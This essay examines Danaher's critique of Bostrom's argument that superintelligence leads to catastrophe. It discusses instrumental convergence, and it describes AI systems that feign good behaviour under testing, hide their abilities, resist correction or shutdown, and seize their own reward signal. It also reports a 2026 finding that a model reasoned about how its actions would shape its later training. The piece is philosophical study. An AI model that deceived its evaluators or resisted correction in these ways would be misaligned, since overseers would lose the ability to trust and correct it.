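# John Danaher's 2014 critique of Nick Bostrom's argument for AI catastrophe

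## Bostrom's argument for catastrophe as Danaher reconstructs it

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then headed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book about machines that would be far better than people at almost every intellectual task. In one chapter he asks whether doom is the default outcome of building such a machine. John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar who by 2015 was lecturing in law at NUI Galway in Ireland, worked through that chapter on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He set out Bostrom's reasoning in numbered steps and considered two objections to it. Bostrom's reply to one of them troubled him, because if a dangerous machine may behave well for as long as people are testing it, no amount of good behaviour seems able to show that a machine is safe. Danaher's 2015 paper *Why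 AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* developed this worry through a comparison with sceptical theism, the view that people know too little to infer from seemingly pointless suffering that God has no reason for it.

The blog series opened on 27 July 2014 with an index, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), and a first post on intelligence and goals. Danaher covered instrumental convergence on 28 July and doom and the "treacherous turn" on 29 July. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), published on 31 July, covered the ways a well-meant design could go badly wrong. In August, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) discussed methods of giving a machine safe motives. Danaher told his readers at the outset that he had read much of the book but not all of it. He also said that "criticising the arguments isn't my primary focus; understanding them is", and his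 reconstruction is accordingly friendly.

### Intelligence, goals and sub-goals

In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. "Intelligence" means skill at working out means to ends. Danaher gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call that person irrational, but an economist would not, as long as the person's preferences are consistent and they go about the counting sensibly. Bostrom's usage is close to the economist's, but he adds that an intelligent agent is very good at getting what it wants, which presumably requires reasonably accurate beliefs about the world.

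A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A sub-goal, or instrumental goal, is something the agent wants only as a means to a final goal. Danaher remarks that Bostrom never seems to define "final goal" in the book, and supplies this reading himself.

The orthogonality thesis, which connects the two ideas, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for it by asking readers to picture the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together in that space, however different they seem to us, and a machine could be very far from both. The "almost" allows for exceptions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. Bostrom also says in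 a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build.

Bostrom argues that we could predict some of a machine's behaviour even if it could have almost any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals.

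Self-preservation helps with most goals because they take time, and an agent that still exists later can help to reach them. Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals unchanged, helps because a future self that had lost a goal would stop working for it. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival, since a program that can copy itself need not care about any one copy. Danaher had doubts about how stable such goals would be. Cognitive enhancement should usually lead to better decisions, but an agent with good advisers may have little use for more brainpower of its own. Bostrom also cites the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. Better technology gets more out of the same inputs, though developing it takes effort. Resources serve almost any purpose once technology can rework matter and energy freely.

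Danaher compares these sub-goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight is useful in nearly every environment, so lineages with very different histories have evolved it repeatedly. Danaher points out that Bostrom's idea is broader, because evolution has in effect one goal pursued in many environments, whereas artificial agents could also differ in their goals. The comparison shows why agents can converge without a common design or shared motive. But Danaher's rule of thumb for identifying a convergent sub-goal is stricter than Bostrom's definition. Danaher looks for something that helps an agent "no matter what" its final goals are, and infers that all agents are likely to adopt it, while Bostrom refers only to a wide range of goals and to many agents.

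### The six steps

Bostrom does not set out his argument formally. Danaher's version, in the third post on Philosophical Disquisitions, runs as follows:

(1) The first mover thesis is that the first superintelligence could, simply by being first, gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future of life from Earth.

(2) The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent.

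(3) The instrumental convergence thesis: a superintelligence is likely to adopt certain sub-goals, among them the open-ended acquisition of resources.

(4) Therefore the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have final goals quite unlike human ones, and would likely have instrumental reasons to keep acquiring resources.

(5) Human beings consist of useful resources, such as conveniently placed atoms, and depend on many more for their survival.

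(6) Therefore, the first superintelligence could have the power and a reason to act in ways that lead to human extinction, either by taking the resources people need to survive or by using people as raw material.

The argument is strongest for a machine with a dull goal and no rivals. Suppose its only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computing power means more digits, and matter and energy can become computing power, so the machine always has a use for more of both. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that it would settle for a modest amount. It would only have to build and launch a single self-replicating probe to open up a large part of the observable universe, so expansion would be worthwhile even where the gains were slight. A machine with a limited goal might also keep acquiring resources. If its task was to make 32 paperclips, it could keep checking that it had really made 32,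 and keep gathering resources for the next check, as long as no other course of action had a higher expected value for it. The pi machine might cooperate with people for a long time because cooperation yielded more digits. If it ever expected to get more digits by destroying the human species, it would do that instead, without any malice.

Bostrom makes this claim about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He concedes that agents that compete with equals, or that lack easy ways to expand, may find large-scale resource acquisition not worthwhile. The first mover thesis therefore supports both the prediction that the machine could carry out its plans and the prediction that it would want so many resources.

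### From "could" to "default"

Nearly every step is hedged. The first superintelligence *could* gain a decisive advantage; its goals *could easily* be alien; it *would likely* have reasons to acquire resources. These premises support the conclusion that extinction could happen, provided they could all be true of the same machine, which is not hard to grant. Bostrom's own wording is a little stronger than Danaher's sixth step. In the passage that Danaher quotes at greater length in 2015, Bostrom says that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". But even "could easily" is weaker than "probably will", and Bostrom asks about the default outcome in his chapter's title.

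Danaher takes that title to mean "Is the creation of a superintelligent AI likely to create an existential risk?" This conflates a likely risk of catastrophe with a likely catastrophe. AI could be likely to create a risk even if the chance of catastrophe is small. "Default" can also mean what happens if nobody takes effective precautions, which is different from what will probably happen once people have taken them.

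A rough calculation shows what a forecast would require. Suppose that someone has built a superintelligence. Let *A* stand for its gaining a decisive advantage, *H* for its having a final goal that gives human survival too little weight, *R* for its pursuing resources in a way that would kill people, and *F* for the failure of everyone's attempts to notice and stop it. The chance of catastrophe by Bostrom's route is then

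$$P(A)\times P(H\mid A)\times P(R\mid A,H)\times P(F\mid A,H,R).$$

The product is about 0.66 if each factor is 0.9, and about 0.06 if each is 0.5. These numbers are only illustrations, but the answer depends heavily on matters that Danaher's six steps leave open. The orthogonality thesis is of very little help in estimating the second factor. It implies that a highly intelligent machine need not be kind, but not how often the machines people build would be unkind. Bostrom does address this when he says that a superintelligence that values only digits of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is an engineering claim and needs its own evidence.

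*Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow's decision-theoretic study of instrumental convergence, addresses the third factor. Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too easily from "useful to have" to "likely to be pursued". Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the odds of failure. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible is unlikely to stop to amass resources, because that would delay the milk.

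To test the thesis more generally, Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function *D* that gives every possible world *W* a number. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum of *D(W)* over all worlds, each weighted by the probability that *W* results if the agent does *A*. He then supposes that the desires are drawn at random, in a way that favours no world over any other. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Biases appear when there are more options or several stages of choice. The agent is then more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep more choices open and, in many cases, acts that preserve its present desires. For example, suppose that an agent that keeps its desires can later choose whichever of two prizes it now prefers, while an agent that changes them will end up with one particular prize. The agent will more likely prefer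 to keep its desires, because the higher of two random numbers is usually higher than a third.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and concludes that convergence supports Bostrom's forecast weakly at best. This result is serious, but it relies heavily on drawing desires at random. Most desires drawn that way have no pattern, whereas Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, for which extra matter is clearly useful. Gallow allows that training a machine for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Whether convergence is dangerous therefore depends on which goals real machines acquire, which cannot be settled by arguing about the space of possible minds.

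Danaher considers two objections to Bostrom's argument. The safety test objection is that rigorous testing before release would show whether an AI is dangerous, and the careful programming objection is that designers can give it safe goals and safe ways of pursuing them. Danaher says that both count against the conclusion but leave the premises alone. That is impossible if the argument is valid, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. The gap between "could" and "default" explains the puzzle. Danaher's sixth step survives both objections, since a superintelligence could still have the power and a reason to cause extinction even if testers would almost certainly catch it. The objections instead weaken the forecast that people attach to that step. Good tests would lower the chance that a dangerous machine goes undetected, and good programming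 would lower the chance that it is dangerous at all. If "default" means only what happens without precautions, neither objection contradicts Bostrom, because each describes a precaution. He needs his replies to them to argue that catastrophe remains likely after people have done their best.

### Two other reconstructions

The philosopher Gregor Betz mapped the same reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), using Argdown, a notation for showing which claims support which. The main thesis in his map is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. Betz uses stronger premises than Danaher does. One is that the machine has the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control, whereas Danaher says only that it could gain the advantage. Another is that all superintelligent systems, whatever their final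 goals, are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible. From these premises Betz derives that a superintelligence is likely to take control of everything and so bring human civilisation to an end. He also includes an argument, absent from Danaher's six steps, that the arrival of superintelligence this century is a serious possibility, because several technological routes lead to it and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves.

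Betz's version reaches a stronger conclusion than Danaher's, one closer to a forecast, but it needs a premise that is easier to attack. If every superintelligence is likely to want all the resources it can get, it hardly matters how often machines have alien goals, so the weakness of the orthogonality thesis doesn't harm the argument. But a premise about every possible final goal is open to counterexamples, such as Gallow's milk-fetching machine or a machine that wants only to destroy itself at once.

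The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, published in the journal *Ratio*. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises but argue that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense, which makes the argument invalid. In their view, the first premise concerns general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal.

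Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Those who fear it suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to protect its winning record. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far outside the game could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it is too narrow to consider whether anything matters more, it might also be too narrow to take over the world.

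Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but would have to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which in most situations would be its current one. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would change this conclusion.

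The charge of invalidity fails against Danaher's reconstruction, which requires only one possible superintelligence that is broad enough to gain power and that keeps a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This does not show that every highly intelligent agent must do so, or that it would end up with goals that are good for people. The two-premise version also does not include instrumental convergence as a premise, so it omits Bostrom's explanation of why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would threaten anyone. Müller and Cannon's point has more force against the forecast. If broad intelligence tends to bring some willingness to reconsider one's aims, harmful final goals may be less likely to last than a survey of logically possible minds would suggest. Müller and Cannon add that they may be wrong,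 and that the risk deserves investigation because so much is at stake.

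## Danaher's doubts about AI goals and careful programming

Danaher's rule of thumb for convergent sub-goals, in the second post on Philosophical Disquisitions, covers all agents and all final goals, which makes it easier to attack than Bostrom's thesis. A single possible agent that would do better by giving up its goals refutes the rule, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers only a wide range of goals and so allows for many such agents as long as they are unusual. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, warns critics that finding one odd goal to which the thesis does not apply does not refute it. But anyone who uses Bostrom's weaker claim to forecast what the first superintelligence will do has to show that this machine's goals and circumstances are not among the exceptions.

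### Changing goals to win trust

Bostrom thinks that agents normally have reason to keep their final goals, but he lists some exceptions himself. An agent might change its final goals so that others would trust it enough to cooperate. It might also have a final goal about which goals to have, or do better to delete a goal that takes too many resources to maintain, given the odds of achieving it.

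Danaher found the trust example odd. He thought an agent that needed partners would more plausibly keep its real goals "in reserve" and pretend to have different ones to satisfy them. He also saw a tension with Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis and his case for catastrophe. Both seemed to assume that final goals would be "stable and overwhelming", and both would lose some of their force if goals changed as easily as these examples suggest.

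Whether pretending beats changing depends on the odds. Imagine a machine that wants only to map the ocean floor. A shipping firm will lend it vessels if it comes to care about the safety of their crews. By the standard of the machine's present goal, working alone is worth 10. A real change of goal is worth 15, because the machine would get the ships but would keep them in port during storms. Pretending to care is worth 30 if the firm believes it and 0 if the firm finds out. If *c* is the chance that the firm finds out, pretending is better than really changing only when

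$$30(1-c) > 15, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At *c* = 0.2 the pretence is worth 24. At *c* = 0.7 it is worth 9, which is less than working alone.

Danaher's doubt is sound for agents whose motives are hard to see, but much weaker for transparent ones. A program's partners may be able to read its code or test a copy of it, which nobody can do with a human business partner. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats this as a real exception to goal preservation, because an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts if others act on what they know of those goals. The change would make deals easier. It is a smaller change than Danaher seems to have had in mind, since an agent can begin to value keeping its word without changing its other goals.

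This is little comfort if the agent is a superintelligence and its partners are people. It might be very good at pretending, and then Danaher would be right that it has no need to change its goals. But a machine that hides its goals to secure cooperation is what Bostrom fears in the treacherous turn.

The worry about stability is harder to assess. In the trust example, the machine changes its goal only because the change serves its present goal. It would still have reason to resist a programmer's correction that did not serve that goal, and Bostrom's argument depends on this resistance. The argument requires harmful goals to last only until the machine is too strong for people to correct them. Bostrom's other exceptions support Danaher's doubt better. A machine that has preferences about its own goals, or that deletes goals that take too many resources to keep, might drop a harmful goal without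 anyone's help, though it might also drop a harmless one.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the standard case for goal preservation, which is that an instrumentally rational paperclip maximiser will, by default, want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. If the maximiser drops its goal at noon, having done everything it should to make paperclips until then, it no longer has the goal afterwards, so it never has the goal while failing to pursue it.

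An obvious reply to the timing argument is that the machine would decide whether to drop its goal while it still wants paperclips. If it chooses acts by how many paperclips it expects them to produce, it will keep the goal. The timing argument can allow for that, because keeping a goal may usually be useful even if rationality does not require it. The argument therefore counts against the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, which is close to Danaher's rule of thumb, but much less against Bostrom's "wide range" claim. It also makes goal stability a question of engineering rather than rationality, since the stability of a machine's goals will depend on how the machine makes its choices.

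Gallow's decision theory gives some idea of what "usually" might mean. In his prize example, the agent compares the better of two random values with a third. If the values are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. Gallow also describes a machine that can get what it wants only by letting its desires change. Its sole desire is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes the machine want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions that a real machine would face, so he can't say how common each kind of case is, though he expects keeping desires to be the better choice in a great many.

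Gallow doubts that this makes catastrophe the default. A machine that wants to keep its desires may resist being shut down for reprogramming. It also has some reason to get rid of people, because they are a lasting threat to those desires, but people might also be useful to it. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow therefore calls for empirical work on whether future systems will want anything and, if so, what.

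Two papers from 2026 criticize the same gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that an agent can value keeping its options open, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause an existential catastrophe to preserve them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that a machine may have a rich set of final goals, and that what serves one goal need not serve the whole set. If a machine's goals are to make paperclips and to obey its owner, resisting shutdown might produce more paperclips but would mean disobeying the owner. This kind of conflict doesn't arise in Bostrom's simplest examples because each machine has only one final goal.

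Some evidence about a real system came in October 2026 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later training. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, but came across it in transcripts of standard tests, in settings that mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, the model sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and so make similar actions more likely later. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's elaborate reasoning, during reinforcement learning, about how to earn reward.

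GLM-5.3 seemed to think that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, so it was not defending a harmful goal. Occasional reasoning of this kind also does not establish that the model has a fixed final goal in Bostrom's sense. But a machine that behaved well in training to keep a bad goal would have to reason in the same way. In 2014 Danaher could only imagine an agent that waited to act on its goals, whereas GLM-5.3 has now produced part of the reasoning such an agent would need, without being asked to.

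### What it means to promote a goal

Keeping a goal is dangerous only if pursuing it is dangerous. Bostrom's argument here relies on the idea that resources help with almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "help", or "promote", means. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. On the natural reading, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than some baseline would, but Sharadin finds problems with three general baselines. The first is doing nothing. Suppose that a job applicant will get the post only by leaving the committee alone. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it cannot make success more probable than doing nothing does. The other two baselines fail in similar ways.

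Bostrom's claim then becomes harder to defend. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but this is alarming only if the machine has no option in between. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources is alarming in many more situations, but many goals don't benefit from it. For example, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar if Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner store.

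Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If a machine's goal is to count every grain of sand, counting another grain promotes that goal, but owning another planet does not, even if it would make a complete count more likely. On this view, acquiring resources in itself promotes only goals that are partly about having resources.

Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem better. Sharadin replies that Bostrom has not shown such goals to be common among possible goals. He also agrees with Gallow that pursuing an enormous quantity is harder than pursuing a moderate one and can fail in worse ways. This point is weakest in the case that worries Bostrom most, a machine that has no rivals and can expand easily. Still, Sharadin's argument shows that danger depends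 heavily on the content of the goal, which the designers may have some influence over.

### Careful programming

The careful programming objection, step (9) in Danaher's numbering, relies on designers to make the machine's goals safe. Danaher first reports an answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom he describes as Bostrom's collaborator. Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, so a goal system that is 90 per cent right does not deliver 90 per cent of the value. He compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent like him. He also imagines aliens who share nearly all human values but are much less prone to boredom. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one wonderful experience with tiny variations.

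This would be a terrible waste of the future, and so an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if nobody died. But the phone number analogy makes the claim look stronger than it is. One wrong digit always spoils the call, whereas Yudkowsky says that there are "multiple dimensions" of value whose loss would be ruinous, so errors in other dimensions may be harmless. The thesis also assumes that designs hostile to human interests vastly outnumber compatible ones. But programmers don't choose designs more or less at random, so the proportion of hostile designs doesn't show how often they would fail to build a compatible one.

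Bostrom accepts that many AI projects will fail harmlessly. He calls a failure "malignant" when the machine is powerful enough to turn a small mistake in its goals into a disaster.

One form of malignant failure is perverse instantiation, Danaher's step (10). People choosing a goal overlook strange ways of achieving it, because innate and learned habits of thought filter them out. A superintelligence may lack those filters. Told to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, which is more efficient than thinking up jokes. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it could put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. Each patch blocks only a trick that someone has already thought of, which is good evidence against making a superintelligence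 safe with a list of prohibitions, but weaker evidence against designs that do not depend on such lists.

Step (11) is infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for a goal that seemed innocent. A machine built to maximise its future reward signal could seize control of the signal, fix it at full strength and then use every available resource to keep it there. Bostrom also imagines a machine that converts the solar system into computing matter to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. (A third category, "mind crime", concerns harm to conscious beings that a machine simulates. Danaher considers it less important to the argument.)

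### A target of one million paperclips

Bostrom doubts that a machine would stop once it reached a fixed target. As in his example of the 32 paperclips, it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. If its target were a million paperclips, it could reduce the remaining doubt by making more, or by building an enormous computer to check its reasoning. If it cared only about success, it would use any amount of matter for even the smallest gain in certainty.

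The argument fails if using resources costs the machine something. Let success be worth 1, let *e* be the increase in the probability of success from another round of work, and let *k* be the cost that the machine assigns to the resources involved. It carries on only if

$$e > k.$$

In Bostrom's story *k* is zero, so any positive *e* is enough to keep the machine working. If a careful count leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that the machine has fallen short, further work can add at most one billionth to the probability of success, so a penalty of one millionth per round makes it stop. The same penalty would not have kept it from making the paperclips in the first place, because making them raised the probability from almost nothing to almost one. The designers can therefore choose from a wide range of penalties, unlike in Yudkowsky's phone number example, where every digit has to be right.

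Penalising the machine for using resources would also help with another proposal Danaher discusses, which is to let it stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success. Bostrom objects that it might not reach 95 per cent in a way that people would find natural. A small workshop and a planet covered in factories might both pass the threshold, and without the penalty, the machine would have no reason to prefer the workshop.

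The designers would still have to define "resources" correctly. If the penalty applied only to resources the machine used directly, it could build a second machine to expand on its behalf. Perverse instantiation would then recur because the penalty was poorly defined. Careful programming may therefore be hard even for the paperclip target, but Bostrom's argument from uncertainty doesn't show that modest goals must lead to vast construction.

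### Understanding what people meant

The machine in the smiling example takes its instructions absurdly literally. Danaher mentions that the critic Richard Loosemore had recently objected to this picture because it assumes a particular style of AI system and development that nobody has to follow. The example seems to require a goal that programmers write down in words or code, and a powerful intelligence that follows it to the letter. In a different design, the machine's understanding of what people meant could determine what it does.

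Bostrom replies that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It would care about their intentions only as a means to that goal. For instance, it might work out what they intended so that it could play along until nobody could switch it off or change its goal.

This reply has held up better than the example that prompted it. By 2026 language models understand ordinary instructions well. When asked for ways to make people smile, they suggest jokes or small kindnesses, without needing a rule against paralysis. Their developers train them on examples and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing down a final goal for them to take literally. Loosemore was right that AI could be developed differently, and nobody now needs to fear that a capable machine will be unable to understand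 what a request means.

Understanding a request is different from acting on it. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model can explain an action's consequences and how much that knowledge influences what it does. A model that has worked for a long time to get past an obstacle may give little weight to consequences it could describe perfectly well. The post cites recent incidents as some evidence of this. Models can also misjudge what their developers want. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that following every instruction will earn reward, when the test is meant to check that it refuses dangerous ones.

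Neither failure requires a hidden final goal or a plan to deceive anyone. Both support Bostrom's general claim that understanding does not guarantee the right behaviour, but they don't prove his more frightening one, about a machine with one settled goal and a separate, purely instrumental interest in what people meant. Such a machine is possible, but good performance on ordinary requests can't show how often training would produce one, because a machine that was only pretending to cooperate would perform well too.

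Danaher ends his discussion of paperclips by admitting, "I don't know what to make of all this." He thinks Bostrom seems to treat the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities become, and may be right to do so. But Danaher finds it hard to say what the modal standard should be for an advanced AI, meaning how probable a scenario has to be, beyond merely possible, before an argument may rest on it. He says outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable once such a machine exists.

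## Safety tests, the treacherous turn and Danaher's main objection

Critics of predictions of AI catastrophe ask why developers could not test a superintelligence before releasing it, as they normally do with other systems. Danaher gives the example of a self-driving car, which has one definite goal, to reach a destination safely, and which its makers test rigorously in restricted conditions before they sell it. The critics also complain that people who predict catastrophe rely on armchair theorising and pay too little attention to how engineers work. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), Danaher presents the safety test objection as step (7): developers could test an AI in a constrained environment before release, and rigorous testing should ensure that it poses no existential risk.

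Danaher describes the test more fully in his 2015 article. The developers keep the machine in a "box", a controlled environment that simulates real-world situations. They run repeated trials and let the machine out once they are satisfied that it seems to pose no risk to human life. They are reasoning by induction that the machine is probably safe because it has behaved well in every trial so far.

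### Why good behaviour might mean little

Bostrom's answer relies on his idea of convergent sub-goals. A machine with the goal of getting out of the box has a reason to behave well inside it, whatever it would do afterwards. Good behaviour under test is therefore "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". An unfriendly machine that understood its position would keep behaving well until it was too strong for humans to stop.

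Danaher points out that people do this all the time. An ace pool player may play badly for a couple of games until his opponent bets a large sum on the next one, and then show his real skill. In the 2015 article, Danaher also imagines pretending to have no interest in a colleague's research so that the colleague will reveal all of it, and then publishing the ideas as his own. He calls it "playing dumb" when a machine hides its abilities, as the pool player does, and "playing nice" when it hides its intentions, as the false friend does.

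Playing dumb is riskier for a machine than for a pool player, who loses only two low-stakes games. Developers may retrain or scrap a machine that does badly in its tests, so it would have to hide enough ability to avoid alarming them while showing enough to be kept. Bostrom's example is consistent with this, since his machine fails only some of the harder tests. Playing nice is less risky in this respect, because the machine is also doing the work its developers want.

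In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom tells a story to explain how a good safety record could mislead careful people. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AIs. Engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. Then a group of researchers builds a far more general machine, whose conduct in its test environment improves as its intelligence grows. Anyone who still objects has to contend with a history of false alarms, a clear statistical trend, industries with a lot of money at stake and researchers whose field has worked towards this for most of a century. The researchers let the machine out, and it destroys them. Bostrom's moral is that "when dumb, smarter is safer;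 yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

The story is a good answer to anyone who relies on the safety record of self-driving cars. Those cars have accidents because of incompetence, so the accidents become rarer as the cars become more competent. A falling accident rate is evidence of skill, but it is weak evidence of what a machine with excellent judgement would choose to do. However, Bostrom stipulates that the machine in his story is unfriendly. He describes how a disaster could follow a good safety record, without giving any reason to think that it often would.

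### Two definitions of the turn

Danaher's step (8), the treacherous turn problem, is that an AI can appear to pose no threat during development and testing but, once it is in a strong enough position, start to optimise the world in ways that threaten human existence. He says his wording differs from Bostrom's, but he doesn't think the changes do the concept "great violence".

In Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. When it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation", forms a singleton and begins to optimise the world directly according to its final values. As Bostrom (2005) defined it in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy.

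Danaher's definition is broader than Bostrom's in some ways. It does not require the machine to become more cooperative as it gets smarter, so it covers a machine that plays dumb and looks harmless. Nor does it require a sudden strike or the creation of a singleton, so a gradual loss of human control could count. It is narrower in making the threat to humanity part of the definition. A machine with kind final values that seized power without asking anyone would fit Bostrom's wording but not necessarily Danaher's. The most important change is the word "can", because it describes a possibility rather than the course of events Bostrom describes, and good test results can't refute the claim that something is possible.

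Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. A machine might not want to survive if it expected its programmers to replace it with another machine that had a similar goal. It could then malfunction in some interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it drew a false lesson and trusted its successor more.

Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that does not begin with a plan to deceive anyone. A machine's final goal is to make the sponsor of its project happy, and at first it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being delightful company and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It implants them if it is already strong enough, and otherwise may hide the idea until it is.

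The pool player is a poor model for the sponsor's machine. He knows all along that he is hiding something, whereas the machine has no secret intention for testers to find until it thinks of the electrodes. The fault is in the goal its designers gave it, as in the example of the paralysed smiles. Danaher mentions that a machine might suddenly happen upon a treacherous way of achieving its goal, but his objection is mostly about deceit.

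### The objection in 2014

Danaher grants that the treacherous turn is plausible on its face. A system capable of strategic planning could do this, and one that was indifferent to time could hide its intentions for a very long time. But he thinks that accepting this has "some pretty profound epistemic costs". A belief has an epistemic cost when it forces its holder to distrust evidence that people normally rely on. In this case, no amount of empirical evidence seems able to rule out that an AI will later turn on people. Danaher adds that the problem is even worse, because a dangerous AI might already exist and be concealing its intentions and powers.

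Danaher writes that he doesn't "quite know what to make of this." He calls Bostrom "a pretty rational, bayesian guy", meaning someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. He expects such a person to heavily discount the chance of a treacherous turn after a lot of good evidence that an AI was harmless. But he finds no such qualification in the chapter, so he cannot tell whether Bostrom accepts the unwelcome consequences of his argument. Danaher does not treat these consequences as a refutation, because Bostrom may be right, in which case people will have to live with them. He also suggests that Bostrom's worry may depend more on his answer to the careful programming objection.

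As Danaher words it, the objection is less damaging than it sounds. No amount of inspection can rule out a bridge collapsing next year, but engineers accept this because inspection can make a collapse very unlikely. Believing in the treacherous turn has severe consequences only if good behaviour does little even to lower the probability of such a turn. Bostrom's claim that friendly and unfriendly AIs would behave alike does suggest this, but only for machines clever enough to realise they are being tested and to plan accordingly.

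### Evil, God and sceptical theism

Danaher developed the objection in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. He announced the article in an April 2015 blog post, *New Paper* (2015), under the heading "The Epistemic Costs of Superintelligence". People often compare fears or hopes about AI to religion in order to mock them, as in the phrase "rapture of the nerds", but Danaher says that he writes from sympathy and wants to "debug" Bostrom's reasoning to make it stronger.

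His comparison begins with the problem of evil, an argument against the existence of God. Theists traditionally believe that God is perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing. Such a being would allow suffering only if some greater good logically required it. Philosophers call suffering that no greater good requires "gratuitous", and a single clear case of it would count heavily against God's existence. The philosopher William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argues that because its pain doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, it probably isn't.

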